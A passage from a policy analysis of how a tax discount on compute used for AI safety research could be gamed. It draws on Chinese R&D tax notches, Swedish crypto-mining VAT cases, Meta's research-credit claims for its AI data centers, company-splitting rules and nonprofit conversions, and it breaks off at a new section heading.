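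Some of the Chinese methods carry over to AI developers better than the Chinese percentage does. Bunching shows up only among hundreds of firms, and there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, but the comparison of expense categories can work on a single company. If the share of compute a developer reports as safety work jumps from 5% to 15% in the first year of a discount while the share for product testing falls by ten points, an auditor should first ask whether product testing was relabeled as safety work. This works only if the developer reported all its compute by category before the discount existed, so a government considering a safety tier should collect those figures first. Shares would be more useful than amounts because total compute grows so fast that every category may rise at once.

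### When a threshold works better than a credit

Chen and colleagues found that a notch can produce real research at a lower cost than an ordinary tax credit when relabeling is common, even though notches have looked like a mistake so far, most clearly in Haykel's arithmetic for a US safety credit.

The study compared the Chinese programme with a simplified version of the US research credit, which pays 20% of spending above a base amount. It measured the ratio of tax revenue lost to real research gained, so a lower number is better. The ratio was about 2.5 for the Chinese programme. For the simplified credit, it was about 0.15 if firms relabeled nothing, but 4.13 if they relabeled 24% of what they reported. The two ratios were equal when firms relabeled about 14%.

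The credit deteriorates this fast because it is supposed to pay only for the increase in research. Suppose a firm would spend $100 million on research without the credit, its base is also $100 million, and the credit leads it to spend $104 million. If it reports honestly, the government pays 20% of the $4 million increase, or $0.8 million. If relabeled spending makes up 24% of what it reports, it reports about $137 million, and the government pays $7.4 million for the same $4 million of new research.

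This result depends heavily on an assumption about auditing. Firms must apply to the Chinese programme, and officials examine a limited number of applicants. Any firm with research spending can claim a credit, so the same number of auditors would cover many more claims, and each firm would run less risk. The researchers therefore assumed that relabeling is cheaper under a credit. When they kept the cost as high as in the Chinese programme, firms did not relabel at all under the credit, and the credit was clearly better.

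So the application and the audit, rather than the notch itself, discourage relabeling, and a government could require both for a proportional discount. With so few frontier developers, the government would not need a threshold to keep the number of claims manageable. The case for a notch is stronger for a scheme open to thousands of start-ups.

In the simulations with the threshold at 6% of sales, lowering the preferential tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabeled share of reported research by almost ten percentage points. The bigger tax cut also drew in firms with worse research opportunities, which had more reason to relabel. A wider price gap between purpose-based compute tiers would probably also lead to more claims and more exaggeration per dollar claimed.

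Chen and colleagues still judged that the programme could be worth having. If research benefited only the firm that did it, the programme would lower welfare by 0.14%, mostly because firms use resources to get certified and to relabel spending. The time accountants spend on avoiding tax is a loss to everyone, even though the avoided tax itself is mainly a transfer. But firms also learn from one another's research. The programme breaks even if doubling average research raises the productivity of other firms by 6.9%, and some earlier studies put the figure at around 20%. At 20%, the programme raises welfare by 0.27%.

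A safety tier could pass a similar test, since other developers can use published safety research. But a subsidy gained by relabeling would do more harm in this case. A Chinese manufacturer that relabeled its travel budget as research in effect got a travel subsidy, whereas a developer that relabels a training run as safety work gets cheaper capabilities, with the risk to safety that Jensen and colleagues modelled.

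### American and British research relief

The researchers who studied China say relabeling is probably a more severe problem there than in rich countries, but it happens in rich countries too. *Limits of tax regulation* (Laplante, Skaife, Swenson and Wangerin, 2019) examines "strategic R&D classification" under the US research credit. Classification is also at issue in Meta's claim that its AI data centers are experiments. A credit like the American one is harder to study than a notch because it rewards every extra dollar above the base, so firms have no single spending level to cluster around.

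British studies offer the best evidence that companies' responses to research incentives are not all relabeling. In 2008 Britain raised the size limits below which a company could get its more generous research relief, so some medium-sized companies newly qualified while slightly larger ones did not. Guceri and Liu (2019) found that the newly eligible companies reported more research spending, though relabeling could explain that increase. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2023) found that companies just under the new limit on assets went on to patent more than companies just over it, and that other firms working on similar technology also patented more. Relabeling ordinary spending would not produce new inventions, so at least part of the British response was real research.

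This is consistent with the Chinese result, in which real research and relabeling rose together. Patents can show that a subsidy paid for some research, but a quarter of the claimed spending could still have been relabeled. They would also be a poor measure of AI safety research, which mostly produces papers and code. An evaluator could count those instead, but a developer can publish a paper about a run it would have done anyway.

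### Swedish data centers that described mining as a service

The closest case involving computing itself is in Sweden, where the tax on a data center's equipment depends on what the machines are used for. A business that sells computing services can reclaim the value-added tax (VAT) it pays on servers and electrical equipment. A business that mines cryptocurrency, running calculations to earn new units of a digital currency, often can't. The Swedish Tax Agency reasons that a miner has no identifiable customer, so the activity falls outside VAT. The standard rate is 25%, so a miner that can't reclaim the tax pays a quarter more than a cloud company for the same machine.

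Some miners told the agency that they were selling computing power. *Halv miljard in i razzia mot kryptoföretag* (Karlgren, 2026), a news report based on the agency's press release, describes two rounds of checks. In the round covering 2020–2023, the agency raised 18 companies' tax bills by a total of 1 billion kronor. In the 2024–2026 round, it raised nine companies' bills by 529 million kronor, of which 471 million was VAT and 57 million was penalties.

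Patrik Lillqvist, the agency's head of intelligence, said the companies often used special arrangements to hide their mining. Lillqvist also said the investigations were complex because it was hard to establish who was actually using the equipment and what kind of business went on in the halls.

The agency's totals don't measure how common the practice is, because the agency chose which companies to examine. They do suggest that the practice was financially attractive, since the penalties came to about 12% of the corrected VAT. Before interest and legal costs, a company facing that ratio would gain on average unless its chance of being caught was about 90% or higher.

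Not every company on the list accepts that it misdescribed anything. According to The Energy Mag's *Swedish Tax Scrutiny Shadows Crypto Miners’ Pivot to AI*, two Swedish subsidiaries of HIVE Digital, a listed Canadian company, maintain that they sold computing capacity to identifiable customers. They argue that a company supplying calculations to a mining pool, which combines the work of many miners, is selling the pool a service rather than mining for itself. HIVE cites EU guidance, an advance ruling and the opinion of a Swedish VAT professor. It lost in the administrative court and on appeal, and in July 2026 it asked the Supreme Administrative Court to hear the case. It has set aside 822 million kronor, about $85 million, which is more than its revenue for the quarter.

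The other large dispute concerns Northern Data, a German company that has moved from mining to AI cloud services. The agency has proposed denying two of its subsidiaries about 518 million kronor, a figure that includes possible penalties. In September 2025 investigators searched sites in Germany and Sweden and arrested four people on suspicion of VAT fraud. No court has made a criminal finding against the company. It argues that the authorities misunderstood its cloud business and its older mining business, and that the agency may have relied on incomplete operational data.

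Both companies were disputing who the customer was at least as much as what kind of computation it was. A perfect record of what the machines computed would not have settled the dispute, because the tax also depended on who controlled the machines and whether the contracts matched what actually happened. A safety tier would raise the same questions whenever a developer rented its chips through a subsidiary or an outside laboratory.

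The tax dispute has also changed what the machines do. HIVE said in March 2026 that the agency's demands could make its existing business uneconomic in Sweden, and it began to replace mining with AI computing there. Evertiq's *HIVE köper datacenter i Boden* (2026) reports that it has since bought a 32-megawatt data center in the northern town of Boden, where it is closing its mining operation. Tax was only part of the reason, since the company was already expanding into AI, but this is still a real change of activity in response to a price gap. Crowdfund Insider's *Sweden Targets Boden Crypto Miners with Extra Tax Bills*, however, describes some operators as rebranding their sites as AI infrastructure while the authorities still class much of their past activity as mining.

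Sweden had a second, poorly drafted computing subsidy, a reduced electricity tax for data centers. In *Poorly prepared initiative on reduced energy tax for data centres* (2022), the Swedish National Audit Office concluded that the government had no well-founded basis for deciding which companies or types of data center should qualify, and put the cost at just over 1.3 billion kronor up to 2021. The government abolished the reduction in July 2023 for all data centers, whether or not they mined cryptocurrency. The reduction had been large enough to give operators a strong reason to care how tax law defined their business. HIVE said its removal added about 0.30 kronor to the price of a kilowatt-hour. For a 32-megawatt site running at full load, that comes to roughly 84 million kronor a year.

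No government or cloud company is known to have published comparable figures on the misuse of free cloud credits for researchers, or of the vouchers some Chinese cities use to subsidise rented computing. The Swedish audits are therefore the best evidence on how operators describe their computing when a tax depends on it, but they probably understate how hard such descriptions would be to check for AI. Much of HIVE's mining equipment used chips built only for mining, which can't train a language model, so an inspector could tell from the hardware what the machines were capable of. Inspecting the hardware in an AI data center wouldn't distinguish safety work from product work, because both use the same chips.

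## Meta's claim that its AI data centers are experiments

Meta has already sought a research subsidy for AI chips on a very large scale. The New York Times reported on September 30, 2026, that Meta claims the US research credit for the chips in its AI data centers, telling the IRS that the centers are a giant experiment that could fail. Tax returns are confidential, so the newspaper's account of these claims relies on four people with knowledge of Meta's operations. The size of the credits comes from Meta's securities filings.

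According to C-Level's *Como a Meta usa data centers de IA* (2026), a Portuguese translation of the Times report, Meta classes the data centers as "pilot models" and the chips as supplies for the experiment. It began doing this two years ago. According to Dina's summary of the report, *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments* (2026), two of the Times's sources said that Meta labels chips bound for AI data centers differently from chips bound for ordinary ones. The labels alone are not suspicious, because a company with both experimental and ordinary data centers would need to tell their chips apart. Whether the claim is sound depends on what makes the AI data centers experimental, which Meta declined to tell the Times.

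### What the research credit pays for

Congress created the research tax credit in 1981 to encourage companies to attempt inventions that might not succeed. It applies to supplies used in research, rented computer time, part of what a company pays outside researchers, and the wages of people who do, supervise or directly support research. Thousands of companies claim it, mostly for wages.

To qualify, the work must seek technological information for a new or improved product or process. At least 80% of it must also be a process of experimentation, in which the company tests ways to resolve uncertainty about whether it can develop the product or process, how to develop it, or how to design it. Work done after commercial production begins does not count.

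Many large companies use a formula that gives a credit of 14% of research spending above half the average for the previous three years. A qualifying $30,000 chip earns $4,200 in the first year, but it also raises the average for the next three years, which reduces later credits by $2,100 in total. The discount is therefore between 7% and 14%, before adjusting for the tax deduction on the same spending. That is far below the 40% discount in the earlier example of a safety tier.

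The credit has one defence against relabeling. A company that starts claiming a new kind of expense must also count that kind of expense in the earlier years that set its average, so it can't create an increase just by changing a label. But this defence does little if the company says its earlier data centers were not experiments, because then it has no data center expenses to add to those years.

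### How a data center could be a pilot model

Treasury's regulations, revised in 2014, define a pilot model as a representation or model of a product, produced to evaluate and resolve uncertainty while a company develops or improves that product. A pilot model can be fully functional, and it still qualifies if the product succeeds or if the company will use the product in its own business.

Proven Nvidia chips could count as part of an experiment if an unproven data center can't be tested without them. Similarly, when a carmaker tests a new kind of suspension on a prototype, the ordinary tyres can count as part of the experiment because the engineers can't test the suspension without them. Courts have also accepted that a finished, working product can be an experiment. The shipbuilder Trinity Industries claimed the credit for six ships that were each the first of a new design, and in 2010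 a federal court in Texas accepted the claim for two of them, although Trinity had sold the ships to customers.

*Senators Want to Know Why Meta Claimed $6.6 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that clusters drawing a gigawatt of power raise new problems of cooling, electricity supply and networking, and argues that the credit could reasonably pay for part of the engineers' work on them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has told investors that spending on AI is speeding up every major part of the core business, which doesn't sound like an experiment that could fail. Both statements could be true, since a design can be uncertain in 2024 and profitable in 2026. But each data center that works as planned makes it harder to call the next one uncertain. Under the regulations, costs incurred after the company has resolved the uncertainty don't qualify, so a claim for the first cluster of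 a new design is much stronger than a claim for the tenth.

The harder obstacle for Meta is that the definition of supplies excludes land and depreciable property. Depreciable property means assets that a company uses in its business for years and whose cost it normally deducts gradually, and server chips look like a clear example. Ehsan concludes that the servers do not qualify for the credit and that the dispute is most likely about the engineers' labor. However, the Times reported that Meta claims the credit for the chips themselves.

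The pilot-model label is probably Meta's way around this obstacle. If the whole data center is a pilot model, Meta can argue that the chips are materials used in an experiment, not equipment bought for use. Companies that sell their prototypes have an easier case. In 2009 the US Tax Court allowed TG Missouri, a maker of car parts, to count production molds as supplies because it sold them to its customers and so could not depreciate them. Meta, by contrast, keeps its chips and uses them to run its business. Under a separate Treasury rule, research costs generally don't include the component materials of depreciable property, though Treasury added in 2014 that this shouldn't exclude costs that otherwise qualify as research.

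A claim can also succeed in part. When a whole product fails the test, the regulations let the company apply the test to a smaller component, such as a new cooling system. Consider a hypothetical data center with $6 billion of chips, a newly designed $500 million cooling system and $300 million of engineers' wages. If all three qualify, the formula above gives a first-year credit of $952 million. If only the cooling system and the wages qualify, the credit is $112 million. If only the wages qualify, it is $42 million, a drop of more than 95% from the full credit, even though the engineers' work still counts as research.

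### Union Carbide's raw materials

The best-known precedent against Meta involves Union Carbide, a chemical company that tested new processes on working production lines in Louisiana in the 1990s. It sold the chemicals made during the tests as usual, but later claimed the research credit for the raw materials used during the tests, including those it would have used anyway.

The Tax Court accepted in 2009 that some of the projects were real research but refused the credit for those ordinary materials, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2012. Both courts treated the materials as a cost of production that had at most an indirect connection to the research. Union Carbide could therefore claim only the costs that the experiments added, which is close to the rule for dividing a joint cost that counts only what the safety work added.

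The IRS could argue that Meta would have bought the chips anyway to run its advertising, apps and AI models, so only the extra costs of experimenting would qualify, such as chips that engineers ruined in cooling tests. Meta could answer that Union Carbide was testing a process for making a product it already knew how to make, whereas Meta's data center is the product under development. Meta could also attack the precedent, because the appeals court relied partly on deference to the IRS's reading of Treasury's regulations, and the Supreme Court narrowed that kind of deference in 2019.

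Meta's answer works only if Meta was uncertain about the data center as a whole. If it was uncertain only about the cooling and the networking, most of the chips look like Union Carbide's raw materials.

### How much money is involved

Meta recorded research credits of $700 million for 2023, $2 billion for 2024 and $3.912 billion for 2025. The Times found that Meta is now the biggest beneficiary of the credit among publicly traded companies. No filing shows how much of the three-year total of $6.6 billion came from data centers, so that total can't be treated as the size of the disputed claim.

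The growth in Meta's credits gives only a rough idea of how much it claimed for chips. The credits rose more than fivefold in two years, while Meta's research spending rose by about half, to $57 billion. That is consistent with a large new category of expense. But the credit also covers wages, including the value of shares that employees receive. Meta's average share price more than doubled over the same period, which would have raised the credit even if it had claimed nothing for chips. Because the credit applies only to spending above a base, fast growth in wages raises it more than proportionally.

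Meta's reserve for tax positions that authorities might reject is another imperfect measure. It rose from $12.9 billion to $18.74 billion in two years, and the first uncertainty Meta lists is its research credits. Lisa De Simone, a former tax adviser at the accounting firm EY, said Meta's own accountants were telling investors that the IRS might reject the benefits. But the reserve also covers transfer pricing, the subject of Law360's *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*. US accounting rules require companies to set aside such reserves, so the increase is evidence that Meta sees a risk, not that it expects to lose the whole amount.

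The data center claim also explains little of the 2% effective tax rate Meta reported for the first nine months of 2026. *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%* (Gioino, 2026) attributes most of the low rate to an $8.03 billion benefit from a Treasury notice about the corporate minimum tax. Without that benefit, the rate would have been about 17%.

### What specialists and Meta say

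Andre Shevchuck, a partner at the advisory firm BPM who specializes in the credit, told the Times that calling the data centers experimental was rather absurd and out of touch with reality. One person said that some people in Meta's finance department had doubted that the IRS would accept the approach. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group that criticizes corporate tax breaks, argues in *Meta's Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers* that Congress meant the credit to pay for research, not to subsidize whatever equipment a technology company needs.

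Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the company had invested $200 billion in research and development over five years and used incentives that Congress had created for that kind of investment. He defended Meta's research in general but didn't address whether a chip is a supply. Meta has also said that the facilities require real experimentation, according to Gioino. EY, Meta's auditor, approved the plan, which is some evidence that the argument is respectable, but EY isn't disinterested because it has since pitched the approach to other companies.

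### The dispute over Zuckerberg's stock options

Meta had already tested the limits of this credit in 2013, when it claimed that $4.1 billion of stock options exercised by Zuckerberg could count as research expenses because he had helped invent software such as Facebook's News Feed. The IRS is trying to recover the $355 million that Meta saved.

Wages for research qualify, and a founder who designs a product may well be doing research, but a chief executive does many other things. The value of the options also depended on Facebook's share price, so the claimed research expense would have been smaller if the price had been lower, even if Zuckerberg had done the same work.

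In both claims, Meta took a large cost that it had incurred for several reasons, pointed to real innovation connected with it, and put the whole cost in the favoured category. A developer could do the same under a safety tier, for example by claiming all of a base model's training as safety research because a safety team helped design it.

### The congressional inquiry

Senate Democrats were already asking about data center taxes when the Times story appeared. *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Almazora, 2026) describes a separate September 28 inquiry into the four companies' deductions under the 2025 tax law.

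In mid-October seven Democratic members of the Senate Finance Committee, led by Ron Wyden, wrote to Zuckerberg about the research credit. They asked how much of it each year came from microchips, computing equipment and other data center materials, and wanted an answer by October 31. By one measure they cited, Meta could account for more than 10% of all research credits claimed in the United States. They conceded that it "remains unclear exactly how" Meta had saved the $6.6 billion. Common Dreams' *Meta Under Fire for Exploiting Tax Credit to Save Billions* (2026) quotes them as warning that the maneuver violates "the spirit and, potentially, the letter" of the law. The senators made no finding of wrongdoing, and Meta had no legal duty to reply.

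Peter Welch, one of the seven, also asked the IRS commissioner how Meta and other large technology companies use the credit. The IRS may not have a ready answer. A new part of the credit form, Section G, asks companies to break down their claims by project, but the IRS (2025) made it optional for tax year 2025. *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny* (Wu, 2026) reported that a bipartisan group of House lawmakers had also taken up the matter.

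On October 23 Wyden released a draft bill that would remove research credits and several other tax breaks for data centers and put an excise tax on their operators. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents the tax as a way to fund help for workers. Excluding data centers altogether would spare the IRS from deciding which ones are experiments, but it could take the credit away from engineers doing real research on cooling or networks. As of early December, neither the IRS nor Meta appears to have announced anything further about the claim.

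### An untested claim

Tax fraud requires a company to misstate or hide facts on purpose, and no published report accuses Meta of inventing facts. If Meta described its data centers accurately and argued that they meet the definition of a pilot model, it made a legal argument that a court may accept in full, in part or not at all. That would be a generous reading of a loose definition, unlike booking ordinary training under safety project codes.

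The records that would help show whether the claim is abusive or reasonable are not public. It would look abusive if, for instance, Meta had called the tenth copy of a finished design a pilot model, or if its staff had written up the technical uncertainties only after the tax department asked for them. It would look reasonable if engineers' records from before construction listed open problems and the claim stopped once those problems were solved.

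Even if a court accepted Meta's claim about pilot models, the credit could be poor value for the government. Meta's entire research credit for 2025 equals about 3% of its planned capital spending for 2026, which Ehsan puts at $130 billion to $145 billion. A discount that small probably changed little of what Meta decided to build. If so, most of the credit that went to chips subsidized purchases Meta would have made anyway.

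The case is still fairly strong evidence that a large AI developer will test the limits of a rule if the savings are large enough. Meta took a position that some of its own staff reportedly doubted, for a discount that can't exceed 20% under either of the credit's formulas. A safety tier with a 40% discount would save more per dollar reclassified. But this evidence comes from only one company. Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each report more than $1 billion a year in research credits, and according to the Times none of them has flagged the credit to investors as a risk. They may have judged the argument too weak, or not thought of it before EY began offering it.

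Delay also favours the developer. The Times noted that large companies often come out ahead by making aggressive claims and then settling with the IRS. The dispute over Zuckerberg's options, which concerns a claim from 2013, is still going on. If the data center claim takes as long, Meta will have replaced the chips several times before the dispute over whether they qualified as supplies is resolved.

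## Splitting companies and using nonprofit status

A developer can also move the same work to a different organisation, rather than argue about what to call its chips, as Meta did. Suppose a government gives a 40% discount on compute to small companies (up to $20 million of compute a year each), companies that do only safety research, and nonprofit research institutes. The hypothetical developer from earlier, with its $10 billion compute bill, could pursue each of these discounts.

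An AI developer that is far too big to qualify for the small-company discount would have to split into smaller companies to get it. If it formed 25 subsidiaries and each bought $20 million of compute, they would save $200 million in total.

To get the safety discount, the developer could move its safety team, along with the $500 million of compute that qualifies, into a new company. This also saves $200 million, and it is legitimate because the new company does the work the government wanted to pay for. It becomes gaming if the safety company also trains a large base model "for research" and the parent then sells access to it.

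A developer could get the nonprofit discount by working through an existing nonprofit. For example, it could donate $300 million to a research institute, which would use the money to buy compute that would cost the developer $500 million. The institute would then run the experiments the developer suggests and share the results with the developer first.

All these arrangements can have legitimate purposes. Safety evaluators in a separate company can report bad results without the head of product's approval. Many foundations find it easier to fund a nonprofit than a business, and outside investors in one project usually want that project to have its own accounts. A company formed years before the discount existed is less suspicious than one formed the month after, but an official can learn more by checking what moved to the new company. If the staff, managers and machines stay where they were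 and only the name on the invoice changes, the new company exists mainly for the discount.

### "Crack and pack" after the 2017 tax law

The US tax law of 2017 prompted a wave of plans to split businesses. The law lets people who own a business directly or through a partnership deduct up to 20% of its profit from their taxable income. The full deduction cuts the top tax rate on that profit from 37% to 29.6%. Congress denied the deduction to high earners in certain fields, including law, medicine, accounting and consulting. So the partners in a large law firm could not take it, while the firm's landlord could take it in full.

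Tax advisers suggested that the partners put the building into a second company that they also owned and have the law firm pay it rent. If the second company made a profit of $1 million, the deduction could save the partners $74,000 a year, though the lawyers would do the same work in the same offices. The partners could also move the firm's secretaries or its brand into such a company. Advisers called splitting a firm this way the "crack" in "crack and pack".

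Packing did the reverse, combining an excluded activity with enough eligible business for the whole to look eligible. For example, a consultancy might merge with a software company under the same owners and describe its advice as part of the software. Avi-Yonah, Batchelder, Fleming and other tax law professors warned about this kind of reorganisation in *The Games They Will Play*, first circulated in December 2017, before the bill became law.

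Treasury answered the cracking plans with a common-control rule. If the same people own at least half of both companies, the second company's income from supplying the excluded business is excluded too. For example, if the partners' property company gets 60% of its rent from the law firm and 40% from unrelated tenants, only the 40% can qualify for the deduction. Treasury's first draft, in August 2018, excluded the whole company if more than 80% of its business was with the related firm. The final version, in 2019, dropped this threshold and left only the proportional rule.

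To prevent packing, Treasury limited how much excluded work an eligible business can do. A business with more than $25 million in receipts keeps the deduction only if less than 5% of them come from excluded services. For smaller businesses, the limit is 10%. A software company with $100 million in receipts can therefore earn $4.9 million from consulting and keep the deduction on everything. At $5 million, it can lose the entire deduction unless it shows that the consulting is a separate business, so the rule gives some companies a new reason to crack.

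A compute tier could use the proportional rule almost unchanged. If a developer's safety company does 70% of its computing for the parent's product teams, only the other 30% could get the discount. This would make it pointless to form a company just to get the discount on product work. But someone would have to know what the safety company did for its parent, so the rule moves the problem of judging purpose from the developer's own records to the dealings between two companies.

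The rule also depends on its ownership threshold. Lawyers fall outside the rule if they own 49% of the property company and a friend owns 51%. A spouse can't take the friend's place, because Treasury counts shares held by close relatives. The friend could keep 51% of the profit or take the building, and that risk is probably why the threshold works reasonably well for law firms. AI developers have more choice of partners. A chip maker or a cloud company could hold 51% of a research venture and want much the same things from it as the developer does.

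### How California counts affiliates

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, groups companies by control instead of by share of ownership. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its heaviest obligations, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. That total includes the revenue of the developer's affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries.

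Suppose a developer with revenue of $900 million moves all its training into a new company that sells nothing. The group still has $900 million in revenue, so the full obligations apply to the new company. Splitting the training itself probably wouldn't help either, because the law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the model's total compute.

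SB 53 sets no percentage for control, so a minority owner with the right to appoint the board could count. This makes the rule harder to plan around than a 50% line, but also makes close cases harder to predict. Microsoft has a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, rights over its models and a contract to sell it $250 billion of cloud services, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren. It isn't obvious whether this amounts to control. The question hardly matters for SB 53, because OpenAI's own revenue is far above $500 million. Under a discount for small developers, a similar question could matter a great deal to a start-up whose largest shareholder is also its cloud provider.

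The US research credit also uses a common-control rule. Companies with more than 50% common ownership count as one taxpayer when calculating the credit, so a group can't multiply its benefit by forming subsidiaries. The detailed project breakdown on the credit form becomes compulsory for tax year 2026, except for companies with research expenses of $1.5 million or less and receipts of $50 million or less. The IRS explained in October 2025 that the expense limit applies to the whole control group, so a group of twenty subsidiaries with $1 million of research expenses each would have to file the breakdown.

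Joint ventures need a different rule, because each partner may own less than half. The IRS's *§1.41-2. Qualified research expenses* gives the example of two computer companies and an investment bank that form a venture to develop a supercomputer. The computer companies own 30% each and the bank owns 40%. The venture can't claim the credit itself because it doesn't yet run a computer business, but its partners can claim a share if they are all free to use the results. Of every $100 the venture spends on research, each computer company can count $30. The bank can't count its $40, because it is not in the computer business and couldn't have claimed the credit for doing the research alone.

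The partners might try to avoid this by giving the bank a tiny share during the years of heavy research and a large one later. The regulation prevents this by using the highest share the bank can ever receive. If the bank is due 80% in any year, $80 of every $100 is lost every year. A safety tier could treat a venture between a safety institute and a product company the same way, always charging full price for the product company's largest possible share.

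### The rule on rented computers

These rules depend on who owns the companies. The research credit also has a rule based on who owns and uses the computer, and that rule already affects AI developers.

A company can claim the credit for a computer it rents but generally not for one it buys, because the credit excludes depreciable property. (Meta's "pilot model" argument is an attempt to get around this exclusion.) According to The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*, by authors at the accounting firm KPMG, the original credit of 1981 covered rent on any equipment used in research. In 1986 Congress limited this to computers, which small businesses then couldn't afford to buy or lease on their own.

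Treasury added three conditions in 1989: someone other than the claimant must own and operate the computer, it must be off the claimant's premises, and the claimant must not be its "primary user".

Because buying and renting are treated differently, a company could buy $1 billion of servers, sell them to a leasing firm, and rent them back for $300 million a year. It would use the same machines for the same work, but under the formula that many large companies use, the rent could earn a credit of $42 million in the first year and about $21 million a year once it had become part of the company's average. The conditions on ownership and location block the simplest versions, in which the servers stay in the company's building. The primary-user condition blocks versions in which the company moves the servers to another site but remains their only user.

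The statute blocks another version. Suppose two developers each own a data center and, because neither can claim for its own machines, they rent each other's for $300 million. Under OpenJurist's *26 USC 41*, a company can't count its computer rent to the extent that it, or another member of its group, receives money for the use of substantially identical property. Each developer receives $300 million, so neither can count any of the $300 million it pays.

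In June 2026 OpenAI asked Treasury to modernise the regulation. Frontier developers rent in a way that looks a lot like the abuse, reserving whole clusters for months or years, partly for security and partly because large training runs need many chips working closely together. In Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026), the law professor Andrew Leahey argues that a company doing this is buying a real service from a real outside supplier, and that exclusive use alone shouldn't count as ownership.

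It is also unclear what counts as the "computer" that the company primarily uses. It could be a single chip, a rack, a building or a provider's whole cloud region. A developer with exclusive use of one building is the primary user of that building, but it may use only a tenth of the region. Treasury has defined neither "computer" nor "primary user" for this purpose. The KPMG paper suggests that using a machine more than half the time might count as primary use, but it also raises the question of how a customer could check. The customer would need the cloud provider to tell it which servers ran its jobs and who else used them.

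This kind of uncertainty is older than the current boom. In 2014, practitioners writing in The Tax Adviser argued that cloud computing met all three conditions because many customers share the machines. That argument works for a start-up renting a few servers by the hour but gets weaker as the customer gets bigger. As a result, a rule meant to separate real renting from fake renting now depends partly on the customer's size.

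The rule could also reward a pointless rearrangement. Suppose a cloud provider has two buildings and two customers, each of which needs half the total capacity. If each customer gets its own building, each is the primary user of what it rents, and neither can claim. If each customer instead uses exactly half of each building, neither uses more than 50% of either one, and under the KPMG reading both might be able to claim. The amount of research is the same, but the second arrangement is less secure and probably slower.

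Leahey proposes presuming that the customer is buying a service if the provider owns, runs and maintains the equipment, keeps it off the customer's premises and bears the usual burdens of an owner. The IRS could still refuse the credit by showing that the customer bears the risk of the hardware losing value, or is routing its own machines through a shell company to have the arrangement count as a service.

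That is a better test than counting users, but it may not give the largest developers what they want. A customer that commits to paying for five years of capacity, used or not, has taken on most of the risk that the chips will be out of date in three, even though the provider keeps legal title and employs the maintenance staff. Whether such a contract passes would depend on who has to pay if the chips become worthless early, and tax officials would have to read each contract.

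A lot of money depends on the answer. Besides the Microsoft contract, Warren's letter mentions OpenAI's commitment to buy $300 billion of cloud services from Oracle. If a tenth of the combined $550 billion counted as rent for qualifying research, the credit would total about $3.9 billion to $7.7 billion over the life of the contracts, before the adjustment for deductions. A company without taxable profits would have to save the credits for later years. OpenAI had already asked for more than this. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that the company wanted the administration to work with Congress to extend a 35% credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers, servers and electrical equipment.

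Openly asking for a rule change is lobbying, not gaming. But the request is some evidence that OpenAI considers the current rule a real obstacle. If large developers believed they could already claim for reserved clusters, they would have less reason to draw Treasury's attention to the wording.

Treasury does not appear to have answered publicly as of early December 2026. The KPMG authors noted in June that it had never revised the regulation or proposed a replacement. At the end of September, Treasury and the IRS released a list of 121 guidance projects for the following year, with deregulation among the main themes (Nonprofit Law Blog, *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan*, 2026). A looser rental rule would fit that theme, but even being on the list would only commit officials to work on the subject.

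### What nonprofit status proves

A government might avoid these questions about ownership by reserving cheap compute for nonprofits. A nonprofit has no shareholders to pay, so it has less reason to pass off product work as research. American experience suggests that nonprofit status is informative, but how informative depends on who backs the organisation.

US colleges are the closest thing to a test of what happens when businesses become nonprofits. A for-profit college can get at most 90% of its revenue from federal student aid and similar sources, and it pays tax on its profits. Neither rule applies to nonprofit colleges. In December 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published *IRS and Education Could Better Address Risks Associated with Some For-Profit College Conversions*. The study identified 59 colleges that had converted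 between January 2011 and August 2020 and examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Department of Education had reviewed the conversions.

In almost every case, a tax-exempt organisation had bought the college. The GAO found insiders on both sides of about a third of these sales. For instance, a former owner might have created the nonprofit that bought the college, or stayed on as the college's president. An insider can get the nonprofit to pay too much for the college, or to rent its buildings from the former owner at a high price. This lets the former owner keep taking profits out of the college even though it is now a nonprofit.

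The Education Department had approved 35 of the 59 as nonprofits and refused two, while nine were still waiting and 13 had closed before it decided. The IRS had asked too few questions in some cases. Of 11 planned or completed conversions whose applications disclosed insider involvement, it approved two without information such as the purchase price or an independent valuation. The GAO found that the agencies often lacked the facts to tell whether a conversion was a sham. It did not find that a third of the colleges were shams, since a president who stays on may just be good at the job.

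An established nonprofit can also shift costs within its own books. US nonprofits pay tax on income from business unrelated to their charitable purpose, so they can reduce their tax by assigning as many shared costs as possible to that business. *Tax-Motivated Expense Allocations by Nonprofit Organizations* (Robert Yetman, 2001) found evidence in nonprofits' financial and tax filings that they do this.

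Suppose a university's computing cluster costs $20 million a year to run. The university uses it for its own research 70% of the time and rents it to companies the other 30%, earning $10 million. If it divides the cost by hours of use, the rental business has $6 million in costs and $4 million in taxable profit, and owes $840,000 at a 21% tax rate. If the university decides that company jobs are unusually demanding and assigns them half the cost, it has no rental profit and owes no tax on it. Under a purpose-based tier, it would instead want to record company hours as research.

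In 2013, the IRS reported on its audits of 34 colleges and universities. More than 60% of the business-income returns it examined had misallocated expenses, and it raised the colleges' taxable income by about $90 million in total. It chose these schools because their answers to a questionnaire suggested problems, so the rate for all universities is probably lower. Still, these were respectable institutions with professional accountants, and many of their mistakes involved joint costs, which also make a training run hard to divide.

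### Hospital discounts that moved to richer areas

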